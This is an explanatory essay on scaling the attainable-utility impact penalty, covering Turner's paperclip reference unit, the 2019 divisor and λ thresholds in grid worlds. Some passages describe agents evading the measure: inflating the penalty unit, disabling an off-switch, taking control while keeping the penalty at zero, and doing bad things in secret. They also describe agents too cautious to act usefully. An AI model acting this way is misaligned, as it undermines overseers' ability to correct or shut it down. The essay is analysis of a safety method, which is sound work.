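# Normalizing and scaling the attainable utility penalty across tasks and environments

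## What the attainable utility penalty measures and why it needs a unit

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for stopping an artificial agent from doing unwanted damage while it carries out a task. The agent earns reward for the task but receives a penalty for any action that changes how well it could pursue other goals. Alexander Turner first proposed the method in 2018 and has since revised it several times, sometimes with co-authors. Designers have to weigh the penalty against the reward, which is difficult because the two are in different units and the task determines neither unit.

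Designers tell a learning agent what to do through a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent might do. Such rules are easy to get wrong, and the attainable utility penalty is meant to limit the damage when they are. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robot assistant in a factory. A mistake in its reward function might send it to the wrong place, which the designers can notice and fix. But the mistake might also lead the robot to smash an expensive machine on the way, and correcting the reward function won't repair the machine. Designers can't list every such accident in advance, from spilled paint to an injured worker, but these accidents all make many goals harder to achieve, very probably including the one the designers had in mind. So an agent that roughly preserves its ability to pursue other goals should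 also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has written the right one down.

### States, rewards and attainable utility

AUP quantifies an agent's "ability to pursue a goal" using concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step, the agent is in a *state*, s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the robot and each crate and whether the paint tin is upright. The agent then picks an *action*, a. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function R gives the agent a number for taking a in s. The reward function for the task itself is called the *primary reward*.

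A *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35 today. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. An agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A rule that picks an action in every state is a *policy*, and an optimal policy collects the largest expected discounted total. This gives the two quantities on which everything else rests:

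- Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action a in state s now and behaves optimally from then on.
- V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s if the agent behaves optimally from the start, so V(s) is the largest of the Q(s,a) over all available actions.

Both measure *attainable utility*, which is how much reward of a given kind the agent could collect from its current state if it tried. Attainable utility can change without the agent gaining or losing any reward. For example, a hiker halfway up a mountain can't get to the airport as quickly as she could have this morning, so her attainable utility for catching planes has dropped, even though she hasn't missed a flight and may not have one to catch.

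Every reward function has its own Q and V, and an agent can track Q for reward functions it is not pursuing.

### The penalty

Suppose the agent always has a *no-op*, written ∅, an action that consists of doing nothing for one step. Suppose also that the designers supply a handful of *auxiliary reward functions*, R₁ to Rₙ, each with its own Qᵢ. The penalty for taking action a in state s is then

Penalty(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

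The attainable utility penalty for an action is the sum, over the auxiliary reward functions, of the absolute difference between what the agent could attain after taking the action and what it could attain after doing nothing, so the penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

The auxiliary functions need not resemble anything the designers want. In their 2019 experiments in small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent shoves a crate into a corner from which nothing can retrieve it, every auxiliary function that puts a high number on some state with the crate elsewhere permanently loses attainable utility, and the sum of the changes is large. A step to the left changes each Qᵢ only a little, since the agent can step back. Random goals can measure side effects only if attainable utilities for different goals tend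 to change together. The evidence for this in the grid worlds is that five random functions were enough. If the values had been unrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number of functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

The penalty uses the absolute value of the change in attainable utility so that it discourages an agent from avoiding human correction. Getting better at the right goal is not a problem in itself, but gains can also come from evading shutdown. Suppose a robot will be switched off in five minutes if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal, compared with being off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

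The agent's new objective is its *modified reward*:

R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a)

Here λ (lambda) is a weight of zero or more. At λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary reward maximizer, and as λ grows it becomes more cautious. Turner and colleagues compare λ to the regularization parameter in supervised learning, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, and suggest reading it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong R might be. The arithmetic below assumes an agent that maximizes the modified reward. Turner now considers it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals, and holds that reward instead shapes the agent's internal computations during training.

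### The same choice in different units

Without a divisor, the penalty depends on choices that should not matter. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward function, and the agent can either act and earn 1 unit of primary reward or do nothing and earn 0. The choice does not affect anything later. Acting lowers the auxiliary Q from 10 to 9, so the penalty is 1. With λ = 0.5, the modified reward for acting is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing, so the agent acts.

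Multiplying the auxiliary reward function by 10 does not change the goal it describes. Every policy's total reward grows tenfold, so the best policy is still the best. But the auxiliary Q now falls from 100 to 90, so the penalty is 10, the modified reward is 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, and the agent does not act. With the new units, the agent acts only if λ is below 0.1, whereas in the original units it acts at any λ below 1.

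Turner and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by a positive constant c and adding a constant b multiplies the penalty by c. The constant b has no effect because it adds the same amount, b/(1 − γ), to both of the Q-values being compared. The raw penalty therefore depends on the unit of the auxiliary rewards but not on where their zero lies.

Designers can fix the unit by convention, as the 2019 experiments did by keeping all auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, but a convention is not always available. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the method to a much larger game world, where random rewards for every state would have been far too slow to learn from. Its auxiliary reward was the output of a neural network that compresses the agent's view of the game, in the default setting to a single number.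 Training determined the unit of this reward, and the paper reports that auxiliary reward is not comparable from one trial to the next.

Even with rewards fixed to a range from 0 to 1, the penalty still depends on the discount factor. A reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted value of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The action in the example could have permanently cut an auxiliary reward from 0.1 to 0.09 per step. At γ = 0.99 this lowers the discounted value from 10 to 9, and the agent takes the action. The same effect on the world at γ = 0.999 lowers the value from 100 to 90, and the agent does not take it.

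Unlike changing the unit, changing γ does not scale all penalties by the same factor. Turner and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that if the agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, in at most k steps each way, then no reward function with values between 0 and 1 can have attainable utilities in the two states that differ by more than (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For k = 10, this ceiling is about 9.6 at γ = 0.99 and just under 10 at γ = 0.999. Where there is no way back, the general ceiling of 1/(1 − γ) applies, and it rises from 100 to 1,000. Raising γ can therefore make the penalty for wedging a crate into a corner ten times as large, while barely increasing the penalty for pushing a crate that the agent can push back. This is defensible in a measure of impact, since permanent damage matters more to an agent with a longer horizon, but it means that multiplying λ by a fixed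 factor cannot compensate for a change in γ.

The penalty also depends on how long the comparison with inaction lasts. In an example from Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper, the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. Disabling the switch gets a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) when compared with shutdown, which is 250 at their default γ of 0.996. The penalty is only 1 when the comparison is with a single no-op, because the agent could still disable the switch after one idle step. Turner and colleagues therefore let the action and inaction branches run for several idle steps before comparing them, so that the agent has been shut down in the inaction branch.

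The number of auxiliary functions is also an arbitrary choice. The 2019 penalty sums over the auxiliary functions, of which there were 30 by default. If the designers of the agent in the running example had supplied ten copies of the same auxiliary function, the penalty would have been 10 instead of 1 and the agent would have stayed put, even though the copies add no information about its impact. The 2020 version takes the average, so copies have no effect. But adding nine functions that the action does not affect lowers the average from 1 to 0.1, while the sum stays the same. This problem fades when the functions are drawn at random from a single distribution, because the average approaches a fixed value as more are drawn. With hand-picked functions, both the sum and the average depend on which functions the designers choose.

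### What a divisor can remove

Dividing the penalty by a *scaling term* Scale(s), a measure of size that grows with the auxiliary values, can remove the arbitrary unit. In the running example, if the scale is 10, the scaled penalty Penalty(s,a)/Scale(s) is 1/10 = 0.1. Multiplying the auxiliary reward by 10 multiplies both the penalty and the scale by 10, so the scaled penalty is 10/100, still 0.1. Using ten copies of the auxiliary function also leaves the scaled penalty unchanged if the scale is a sum over the same functions.

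Dividing the penalty by the scale changes how impact trades off against reward and how penalties in different states compare. Because the scale depends on the state but not on the action, dividing doesn't change which of two actions in the same state has the greater impact.

λ is an amount of primary reward, even when the penalty has no units. The modified reward subtracts λ times a pure number from R, and only quantities in the same units can be subtracted. λ is therefore the amount of reward subtracted for one whole unit of scaled penalty, and the same value can produce different levels of caution in different tasks. For the action with a scaled penalty of 0.1 and a reward of 1, setting λ = 12 gives a modified reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the agent does not act. If the designers raise the reward to 10 without changing the task, the modified reward is 10 − 1.2 = 8.8, and the agent acts.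 The same λ is now ten times weaker relative to the reward. To restore the old behaviour, the designers must raise λ to 120, which gives 10 − 12 = −2, ten times the original figure. Turner and colleagues prove the general result that multiplying both R and λ by c leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

λ's dependence on the scale of the primary reward is less troublesome than its dependence on auxiliary units, because the designers wrote the primary reward and know its size. If they rescale it, they know how much to rescale λ. The auxiliary values are learned and can drift without anyone choosing to change them. Still, a λ that worked for a task worth 1 point is a poor guide to the right λ for a task worth 500, whatever the penalty is divided by.

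Even when every unit is fixed, some agents can do more than others. An auxiliary value that falls from 10 to 9 has changed by the same amount as one that falls from 1,000 to 999, but the first agent has lost a tenth of what it could do for that goal and the second a thousandth. Turner and colleagues say that they normalize "with respect to the agent's situation", which seems to favour shares over absolute amounts. Shares can mislead, however. If one robot breaks the only lathe in its workshop and another breaks one of a hundred in a plant, the first loses everything it could still make and the second about one percent, yet each owner is short one lathe. Absolute amounts have a different problem. They would penalize the plant robot a hundred times as much for trivial changes that affect every machine a little, and a λ mild enough to let it work would be far too mild in the workshop. Algebra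 can't settle which measure is right, so a designer who picks a scaling term is also choosing what impact means, knowingly or not.

### What to ask of a scaling term

A scaling term has to be positive in every state. Dividing by zero is undefined, and dividing by a negative number turns the penalty into a bonus for impact. Values close to zero also cause problems. Turner and colleagues show that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that improves its estimates of Q from experience, converges when trained on the modified reward, provided the scaling term is positive and itself converges. The error bound in their proof has the smallest value of the scaling term in its denominator. The smaller that value is, the more a slight mistake in the estimated penalty distorts the reward the agent receives.

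The scaled penalty should also not depend on the arbitrary unit or zero point of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying the rewards by a constant multiplies the penalty by that constant, so it should multiply the scale by the same constant. Adding a constant to the rewards should leave the scale unchanged, because it leaves the penalty unchanged. A divisor made of differences between attainable utilities satisfies this second condition automatically, but a divisor made of the attainable utilities themselves does not.

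The unit should adjust to the situation, so that a penalty of a given size means a comparable degree of impact when the agent moves to a richer environment or looks further ahead.

The agent should also not be able to manipulate the scale. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because the scale depends on the state and the agent's actions change the state. Suppose one early action raises the scale from 10 to 100. Every later action with a raw penalty of 1 is then penalized by λ/100 instead of λ/10. An agent that expects to act a great deal afterwards would accept a one-time penalty to get this reduction, even if the rest of the formula is sound. A constant scale would prevent this, but it could not adapt to the agent's circumstances. Any scale that does adapt gives the agent some influence over it, and the scaling terms tried since 2018 differ a good deal in how much influence they give.

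## Using the cost of a small reference action as the unit

Turner proposed his first scaling term in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 essay that introduced the method. He thought it would be nearly impossible to work out a sensible penalty size by hand. Instead, the designers would pick a small action with acceptable side effects, such as making paperclips, and the agent would estimate the penalty for that action and express every other penalty as a multiple of it. The unit adapts to the agent's situation because the penalty for the small action depends on that situation. Much of the detail in the proposal is meant to keep the agent from tampering with the unit.

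### The objective, step by step

The 2018 version scores whole histories, while the later papers add up rewards step by step. A utility function u gives a number from 0 to 1 to a sequence of actions and observations, and the attainable utility Qᵤ is the highest expected value of u the agent could reach over the next m steps. A switched-off agent gets 0 for every u. The auxiliary set contains every computable utility function, each with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its description. These weights add up to at most 1, so the penalty for any single action lies between 0 and 1. The sum can't be computed, and Turner offers it as an ideal that a real agent would approximate with a small set of functions.

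The agent computes two penalties for each action and uses the larger. The *immediate* penalty compares the action with a single no-op. The *long-term* penalty compares the two after the agent has idled until the end of its plan in both cases, so it catches delayed consequences. The immediate penalty catches effects that fade while the agent waits, such as a temporary improvement to its own abilities.

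For the unit, Turner imagines a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip whenever it receives a signal. Sending the signal is an action like any other, called a_unit. At every time step the agent estimates the penalty it would incur by sending it:

ImpactUnit = Penalty(a_unit)

The agent doesn't have to send the signal to do this, since it has a model of what would follow. It then maximizes

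u(history) − Σ Penalty(action) / (N · ImpactUnit)

where the sum runs over all the actions in its plan. N is a positive whole number, the *impact budget*. It does the job of λ upside down: dividing by N is the same as setting λ = 1/N, so a larger N makes a bolder agent.

Suppose the unit is 0.002 and N is 50, so the denominator is 0.1. An action with a penalty of 0.01 has the impact of five paperclips and reduces utility by 0.1, a tenth of the most the agent could ever earn. Ten such actions subtract 1, the entire maximum. An action with a penalty of 0.12 reduces utility by 1.2, which is more than the agent could ever earn, so the agent will never take it.

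Turner derives that last fact from a theorem he calls action invalidation. If the best plan that begins with some action a has lower expected utility, after subtracting its penalties, than doing nothing, the agent does not choose a. This follows from the decision rule, because doing nothing is always available and never incurs a penalty. Now suppose the scaled penalty for a alone exceeds 1. The rest of the plan can't reduce the total penalty, since every later penalty is an absolute value. Utility is at most 1, so the plan scores below 0, while inaction scores at least 0. In the example, a scaled penalty above 1 means a raw penalty above 50 × 0.002 = 0.1.

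The theorem often rules out more than this. If the agent can expect a utility of 0.6 by doing nothing, acting can add at most 0.4, so the agent won't take any action with a penalty above 0.04. N is therefore an upper limit on the total penalty, measured in units. If a task offers only 0.3 more than inaction, the agent will accept a total penalty of at most 15 units, even when N is 50. Keeping utility between 0 and 1 prevents designers from accidentally making the agent bolder by multiplying the task reward by ten, as they could with the λ of the previous section. They still decide how much of that range a task covers, and the effective limit grows or shrinks accordingly.

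A term for past penalties extends the limit on a single plan to the agent's actions over time. Turner describes a button that adds a penalty of 0.1 per press and offers 0.5 utility. No plan with more than five presses is worth making. But if the agent forgets old penalties whenever it makes a new plan, it can press, fail, plan again and press again forever. Turner therefore adds all past penalties to any plan that involves further action, but not to a plan of doing nothing from then on. After five failed presses, a sixth would have to justify the penalty for all six. The total of past penalties resets to zero at the end of each *epoch*, a period Turner suggests making as long as a century.

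In his own illustration, an agent can paint a square, which is its goal, or walk through a one-way door into a closet. Four equally weighted auxiliary functions reward the square being painted, the square being unpainted, the agent being inside the closet, and the agent being outside it. Painting rules out one of the four, so the penalty is 0.25. With N = 1 and a unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.5, and the agent paints because 1 − 0.5 is better than the 0 it gets for waiting. Entering the closet rules out two of the four, so it has a scaled penalty of 1 and earns no reward. In a companion example, an agent that expects with 95% probability to be switched off can disable its off-switch. Disabling it would raise three auxiliary values from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, for a penalty of 0.95 and a scaled penalty of 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

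Turner sets the unit in these examples by hand. Only the product of N and the unit enters the formula, so N = 1 with a unit of 0.5 gives exactly the same choices as N = 250 with a unit of 0.002. If the product rose from 0.5 to 1, the theorem would no longer rule out disabling the off-switch.

### What the paperclip cancels

The unit is itself a penalty, so dividing by it cancels the scale of the auxiliary utilities, and adding a constant to them doesn't change it. The unit also depends on the agent's horizon. Turner expects it to tune the penalties to the horizon m automatically, as long as m is reasonably long. The crate example from the previous section suggests that this works for permanent losses but not for temporary ones. When a higher γ makes the penalty for wedging a crate into a corner ten times as large, the unit can grow by a similar factor, because the energy used to make a paperclip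 is also gone for good. The penalty for wedging the crate then equals about as many paperclips as before. The penalty for pushing a crate that the agent can push back hardly changes, so measured in paperclips it falls to roughly a tenth.

### Guarding the unit

Inflating the unit weakens the penalty. With N = 50, raising the unit from 0.002 to 0.02 raises the denominator from 0.1 to 1. No single penalty can exceed 1, so the theorem would not rule out any action. To prevent this, Turner subtracts 1.01 from the utility of any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. Because 1.01 is just above the maximum utility, such an action always scores lower than doing nothing.

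Taken literally, this rule forbids a great deal. Suppose that for a typical goal the attainable utility of an agent with E paperclips' worth of energy is E/(E + 125), so that more energy helps but by less and less. At E = 125 it is 0.5, and spending one paperclip's worth lowers it by 0.002. After the agent has spent 25 on ordinary work, spending the next one lowers it by about 0.0025, because each remaining unit of energy matters more. The work has raised the penalty unit by almost a quarter, as the agent would have expected. The rule would need some tolerance, or a test of whether the action has any other purpose, to separate ordinary spending from manipulation.

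Turner proposes a test of purpose called *intent verification*, though he designed it to prevent other tricks. It gives an additional penalty of 1.01 to any action that does not make the agent's main goal more attainable over the epoch than doing nothing would. Sabotaging the paperclip machine so that it burns ten times the energy does not help with the task, so it would incur this penalty. Turner acknowledges that the rule may be too strict. It also depends on the designers being able to divide behaviour into small enough actions, because an agent with an action as coarse as "go to the store and buy food" could hide the sabotage inside that action.

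The device might also have a large impact by accident. The signal could trip a fuse, or reach a machine that someone has rewired. Turner therefore suggests measuring about 50 similar actions and using the smallest nonzero result, so that one faulty device can't inflate the unit. He excludes zeros because otherwise a single device that did nothing would set the unit to zero. A device that barely works still counts, so a single reading of 0.00001 would become the unit even if the other 49 readings were 0.002.

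He also takes the minimum over time, so the agent uses the smallest non-zero unit it has ever calculated. He explains that the unit can be smaller than the impact of a paperclip but not larger. Taking the minimum protects against a sudden odd belief, such as one about an imminent shutdown, that would make the paperclip's impact look large and everything else look small by comparison.

The running minimum prevents much of the inflation that the 1.01 rule is meant to prevent, without having to guess at purposes. Once a low reading is on record, the agent cannot raise the unit above it. The 1.01 rule still matters for the first readings, before there is a record, and for an agent that might keep the current reading high to stop the minimum from falling.

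### A unit that only falls

With a running minimum, an underestimate of the unit is permanent. If an error in the agent's model puts the unit at 0.0002 instead of 0.002 for one step, the minimum stays at 0.0002 even when the next estimate is correct. An action with an unscaled penalty of 0.01 then has a scaled penalty of 1.0 instead of 0.1, and the budget of 50 paperclips allows only as much impact as 5 did before. An overestimate at the same step would have had no effect.

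Even rare errors of this kind matter. If one estimate in a thousand is less than half the true value, an agent that makes one estimate per step has a 63% chance of halving its budget within 1,000 steps. With 50 reference actions and independent errors, it reaches the same chance in 20 steps. Taking the minimum over both actions and steps compounds the problem, because each adds more estimates to pick the lowest from. Designers could clear the recorded minimum from time to time, or raise N to make up for the fall, but then they have to know that the fall was an error.

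Turner intends the errors to make the agent too cautious, which is right for a safety measure, because an agent that does too little is a nuisance, while one that does too much may cause irreparable damage. But the unit's downward drift has a second effect that isn't obviously safe. He argues that recalculating the unit doesn't make the agent's plans inconsistent over time, because an agent never expects its own model to change in a particular direction. That holds for each estimate but not for the minimum of the estimates. Suppose the unit is 0.002 today and tomorrow's estimate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.003. The estimate averages 0.002, but the minimum will be 0.001 or 0.002, which averages 0.0015. An action with a raw penalty of 0.01 has a scaled penalty of 0.1 today. Tomorrow, if the change is only noise and the raw penalty stays the same, the scaled penalty will be 0.2 or 0.1,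 which averages 0.15. The agent can take this into account and still plan consistently, but it then has a reason to take high-impact actions early, before the unit falls.

### Immediate costs, delayed effects and a unit of zero

The agent's penalty for an ordinary action is the larger of the immediate and long-term penalties, but the agent calculates the unit from the immediate penalty alone. Turner does this to isolate the resources used up by making the paperclip. Over a long wait, almost any action slightly changes the chance that people will switch the agent off, which would add noise to the unit.

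This works for comparing resources with resources. Turner lists delayed effects among the open flaws, and they can make the scaled penalty too large or too small. If the paperclip machine has consequences that appear only later, the immediate unit leaves them out, so the unit is too small and the agent too cautious. If the long-term penalty fails to catch the later effects of ordinary actions, those actions are penalized too little. Turner notes that this penalty captures less and less as the end of the epoch approaches, because there is less time left for effects to appear. The immediate unit doesn't shrink to match, so a slow-acting side effect near the end may incur a smaller penalty, measured in paperclips, than it would earlier, which gives the agent a reason to postpone it.

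Dropping the long-term penalty because it is hard to compute makes the problem worse. In 2019, Turner and colleagues kept the penalty of "some mild action" as an optional divisor, but they used a different divisor in their experiments. No choice of unit can make up for a one-step comparison, because the unit only divides the penalty that the comparison produces. In their off-switch example, the penalty for disabling the switch is a 250th of the paperclips it should be. Their learning agent, which looked only one step ahead, disabled the switch.

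Counting only the larger of the immediate and long-term penalties leaves another small gap, because an agent could spread its impact over both. If an action has an immediate penalty of 0.01 and a different long-term effect also penalized at 0.01, only one of them counts. Turner halves N to close this gap, since the larger of two numbers is never less than half their sum.

A separate rule covers a unit of zero. If either the immediate or the long-term penalty for the paperclip is zero at the current step, every action except the no-op loses 1.01, and the agent stops. Turner suggests that the agent also report this, so that people can take it offline. The rule also catches cases where the long-term penalty can't detect anything. For example, if the agent is certain that it will be switched off before the end of the epoch whatever it does, its long-term attainable utilities are all zero and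 no action can change them. The paperclip's long-term penalty is then zero too, which triggers the rule.

The alarm works only if the agent is certain it will be shut down. If the agent believes that the chance of shutdown is 99.9% whatever it does, its long-term penalties shrink to a thousandth of their usual size without reaching zero. A lasting effect that would normally have a penalty of 0.2 now has one of 0.0002, a tenth of a unit in the running example, so only the immediate penalty still deters the agent.

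One commenter on the essay asked whether the device was an actual machine and whether the agent would have any incentive to preserve it. Under the rules above, it would, because if its only paperclip machine breaks, the agent gets a reading of zero and must stop. Protecting the machine therefore becomes part of every task. With 50 devices the incentive is weaker, because the agent can continue as long as one still works.

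### Could the agent do anything useful?

The most damaging objection in the comments was that the measure might not let the agent do anything useful. The commenter pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 for every action would meet all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure except being a natural concept, yet an agent under that penalty would never act. Turner's own measure could have the same effect. Suppose people understand and accept the paperclip action, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to turn the agent off. Turning it off reduces every attainable utility to zero, so a small change in the probability of shutdown changes every auxiliary value at once. More generally, the commenter doubted that a measure could be free of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do something useful.

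How much this matters depends on the size of the unit. With attainable utilities around 0.5, an action that changes the chance of shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point has a penalty of 0.0005. If the unit is 0.002, this is a quarter of a paperclip, and the agent can take the action. But 0.002 was chosen for easy arithmetic. Making one real paperclip is a tiny share of what a capable agent could do, so the unit might be a billionth. With N = 50, the ceiling on any action's penalty is then 0.00000005, and any action that changes the chance of shutdown by more than one in ten million is ruled out. Hardly anything a robot does near people would pass. The designers could raise N to 500,000 to tolerate changes of a tenth of a percentage point, but that would also allow half a million paperclips' worth of every other kind of impact.

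Turner replied that the objection was perhaps true, that he had listed the issue himself, and that he went back and forth on it. He was also thinking of adding usefulness to the criteria. He defended the sensitivity to shutdown as a benefit because it gives the agent some awareness of human values that nobody had to program. An agent that is penalized heavily for changing its chance of being shut down will avoid doing things that people dislike. To strengthen this effect, he suggested that the designers commit in advance to leaving the agent on until the epoch ends, the agent reports a unit of zero, or they see bad behaviour. Such a commitment would also answer part of the objection, because harmless work doesn't change the chance of shutdown if people credibly won't switch the agent off for it.

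Turner acknowledges that, despite this benefit, an agent like this would do small bad things, but only where it was practically sure that people wouldn't find out. It avoids changing the odds of shutdown, and it can do that through secrecy as well as through good behaviour. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that the agent could seemingly do every task in at least one way, and that the number of ways should grow. He later tentatively reported a reformulated long-term penalty that removed the noise from shutdown probabilities. This would greatly weaken the objection, and presumably also remove much of the agent's awareness of human values.

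Another commenter imagined a driving task and argued that a penalty scale suited to a tunnel would make the car shut down near an intersection. Turner saw no problem with the scaling and thought the example was about tasks that are dangerous to interrupt. He said an agent asked to act as a chauffeur would build a self-driving car that needs only one activation. The commenter still has a point about the unit, because a paperclip takes the same energy in a tunnel as at an intersection. Re-estimating the unit at every step therefore doesn't help the agent judge how much more a turn of the wheel matters at the intersection than in the tunnel.

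Choosing a unit also doesn't help when the agent can reduce the penalty itself to zero. One reader described an agent that could seize control in 100 steps. The agent first builds a device that sets it back by one step whenever it does anything other than the no-op. Each step of the takeover then leaves it as far from control as idling would have, so every auxiliary value is the same in both branches and the penalty is zero whatever the unit. Turner mainly hopes to prevent such schemes with intent verification, since building a device that slows the agent down does not advance its task.

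### The same budget with more computing power

Turner expects an agent's penalties and impact budget to stay roughly the same as it becomes more capable, because it keeps recalculating the unit. His example is an agent with a solar system's worth of *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. This agent may still make several times as many paperclips, because it finds more efficient ways to use the budget.

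This works only if the unit shrinks as resources grow and the penalties for other actions shrink in the same proportion. With the formula E/(E + 125), this is roughly true for any action that uses only energy. At E = 125, a paperclip has a penalty of 0.002, and an action that uses ten times as much energy has a penalty of about 0.021, or 10.4 units. At E = 1,250, the paperclip's penalty falls to 0.000066 and the other action's to 0.00067, or 10.1 units. A budget of fifty units therefore allows about the same energy use in both cases, which is what one would want from a unit.

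Actions penalized for other reasons behave differently. For example, an action might raise the chance of shutdown by half a percentage point. At E = 125 the agent has an attainable utility of 0.5 to lose, so the penalty is 0.0025, or 1.25 units. At E = 1,250 it has about 0.91 to lose and the unit is much smaller, so the penalty for the same action is nearly 69 units. With N = 50, only the poorer agent can take the action. A very capable agent under this scheme would thus use resources no more freely and be far more cautious about anything people might react to, so the usefulness objection grows stronger with ability. Turner considers the limiting case of an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe. It could undo the making of a paperclip without losing anything, so its unit is zero and it does nothing. He calls this result trivial and not representative, but the unit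 must become very small before it reaches zero, and errors in the estimates matter most when the unit is small.

Accepting the extra paperclips requires a different assumption, that efficiency is harmless. The budget limits changes in attainable utility, but not how much work the agent does per unit. If the goal is what the designers intended, more work for the same impact is pure gain. But if the goal is wrong in a way the auxiliary functions don't capture, a more capable agent does more of the wrong thing for the same 50 units.

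The claim also depends on the agent keeping its resources. Suppose the agent with 1,250 paperclips' worth of energy loses nine tenths of it in a fire. Making a paperclip again has a penalty of 0.002, and a fresh estimate would set the unit to that value, but the running minimum keeps it at 0.000066. Each paperclip then has a penalty of 30 units, so a budget meant for 50 paperclips is too small for two.

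## Dividing by the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals

A unit based on a small reference action needs a suitable action, plus a good deal of machinery to stop the agent from tampering with it. For their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues instead used a sum that the agent has to learn anyway:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅)

This is the total discounted reward the agent could collect over all the auxiliary functions if it idled for one step and then pursued each function as well as possible. The agent's objective becomes

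R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / SCALE(s)

Dividing the penalty by the sum of the auxiliary values is meant to make it roughly independent of their arbitrary size. This divisor is allowed only if every auxiliary reward is positive, which keeps the sum above zero.

The scaled penalty is the change in the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, as a fraction of what that ability would otherwise be. With positive rewards, an auxiliary value can't fall below zero, so an action that only lowers auxiliary values can't have a scaled penalty above 1. The penalty for increases has no such limit. For example, raising the value from 10 to 50 gives a scaled penalty of 4.

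### The threshold at λ = 1

In most of the 2019 grid worlds, the agent earns a primary reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, and reaching it ends the episode. Once the episode is over the agent can't collect auxiliary reward of any kind, so every Qᵢ(s,a) for that last move is zero. The penalty is then

Σᵢ |0 − Qᵢ(s,∅)| = SCALE(s)

and dividing it by SCALE(s) gives exactly 1. The modified reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, finishing the task is worth less than the 0 the agent gets for doing nothing, so it never finishes. Turner and colleagues point out that this holds even though the auxiliary functions are random and the environments differ.

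Without the divisor, the threshold for λ below which the agent finishes would vary between experiments. At the paper's default discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary value can reach 250. If a typical value is 200 and there are 30 functions, finishing has a raw penalty of 6,000, and the agent finishes only if λ is below about 0.00017. Halving the number of functions would double that threshold.

The value of 1 is slightly off if the agent still collects auxiliary reward for the final move, as the update rule in the paper implies. For a final reward of 0.8 and an auxiliary value of 200, the scaled penalty is 0.996. The difference matters only when the agent hardly looks ahead. At γ = 0.5, an auxiliary reward of 0.8 per step adds up to 1.6, so the agent still collects half of it on the final move and the threshold is 2.

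The threshold also moves with the primary reward, so for a goal worth 500 it is 500.

The threshold tells designers when λ is too large, but not when it is too small. Suppose that the direct route to a goal worth 1 wedges a crate into a corner, which costs the agent 30% of its auxiliary value, and that a detour takes four extra moves with a scaled penalty of 0.01 each. At γ = 0.99 the delay also takes about 4% off the value of the goal. The detour is the better choice if

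0.3λ > 0.04λ + 0.04(1 − λ)

which holds when λ is above roughly 0.13. If there is no detour, the agent has to choose between wedging the crate and giving up. Wedging it and then finishing is worth 1 − λ − 0.3λ, so the agent gives up only if λ is above 0.77. Both figures depend on the layout of the room and on how much the crate matters to the auxiliary functions. SCALE fixes the upper end of the useful range and leaves the lower end to the environment.

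It is also strange to penalize the agent for finishing, since completing a job isn't normally considered damage. The penalty arises because ending an episode counts as losing every ability the agent has. As a result, the agent in this example is penalized λ for finishing its work and only 0.9λ for destroying 90% of what it could do. With λ = 0.5 and no safe route, it would do both, since 1 − 0.5 − 0.45 is still above zero.

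The threshold is much higher if reaching the goal doesn't end the episode. An agent that stays on the goal cell and earns 1 per step forever collects a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99. Destroying all of its auxiliary value in one action would incur a penalty of at most λ, so the agent would accept this to reach the goal at any λ below 100. Turner encountered the underlying problem in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where some later grid-world experiments let the agent stay on the goal and collect reward until the episode ended at step 20. The agent could earn more reward for the same penalty, so he multiplied the primary reward by 1 − γ. This makes an endless stream of 1s worth 1 in total, the same as the single reward in the earlier experiments.

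### Small penalties over a long task

The penalty also applies to harmless movement, because each step takes the agent closer to some places and farther from others, which changes how soon it could collect most auxiliary rewards. If the agent can undo a move in one step and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the move changes each auxiliary value by at most 1, or 2% of a typical value of 50. But the penalty applies at every step, so it adds up over a long task.

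Suppose every ordinary move has a scaled penalty of 0.01, γ is 0.99, and the agent must make n ordinary moves before the one that reaches the goal. The discounted total for doing the task is

γⁿ(1 − λ) − 0.01λ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

Because 0.01/(1 − γ) is 1 here, the total simplifies to γⁿ − λ, and the agent sets out only if 0.99ⁿ is greater than λ. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, it will make up to 39 ordinary moves to reach the goal, but not 40. To get it to walk 200 moves, the designers would have to lower λ to about 0.13, even though no action along the way does any harm. An agent without the penalty would set out from any distance, because the discounted value of the goal is always positive.

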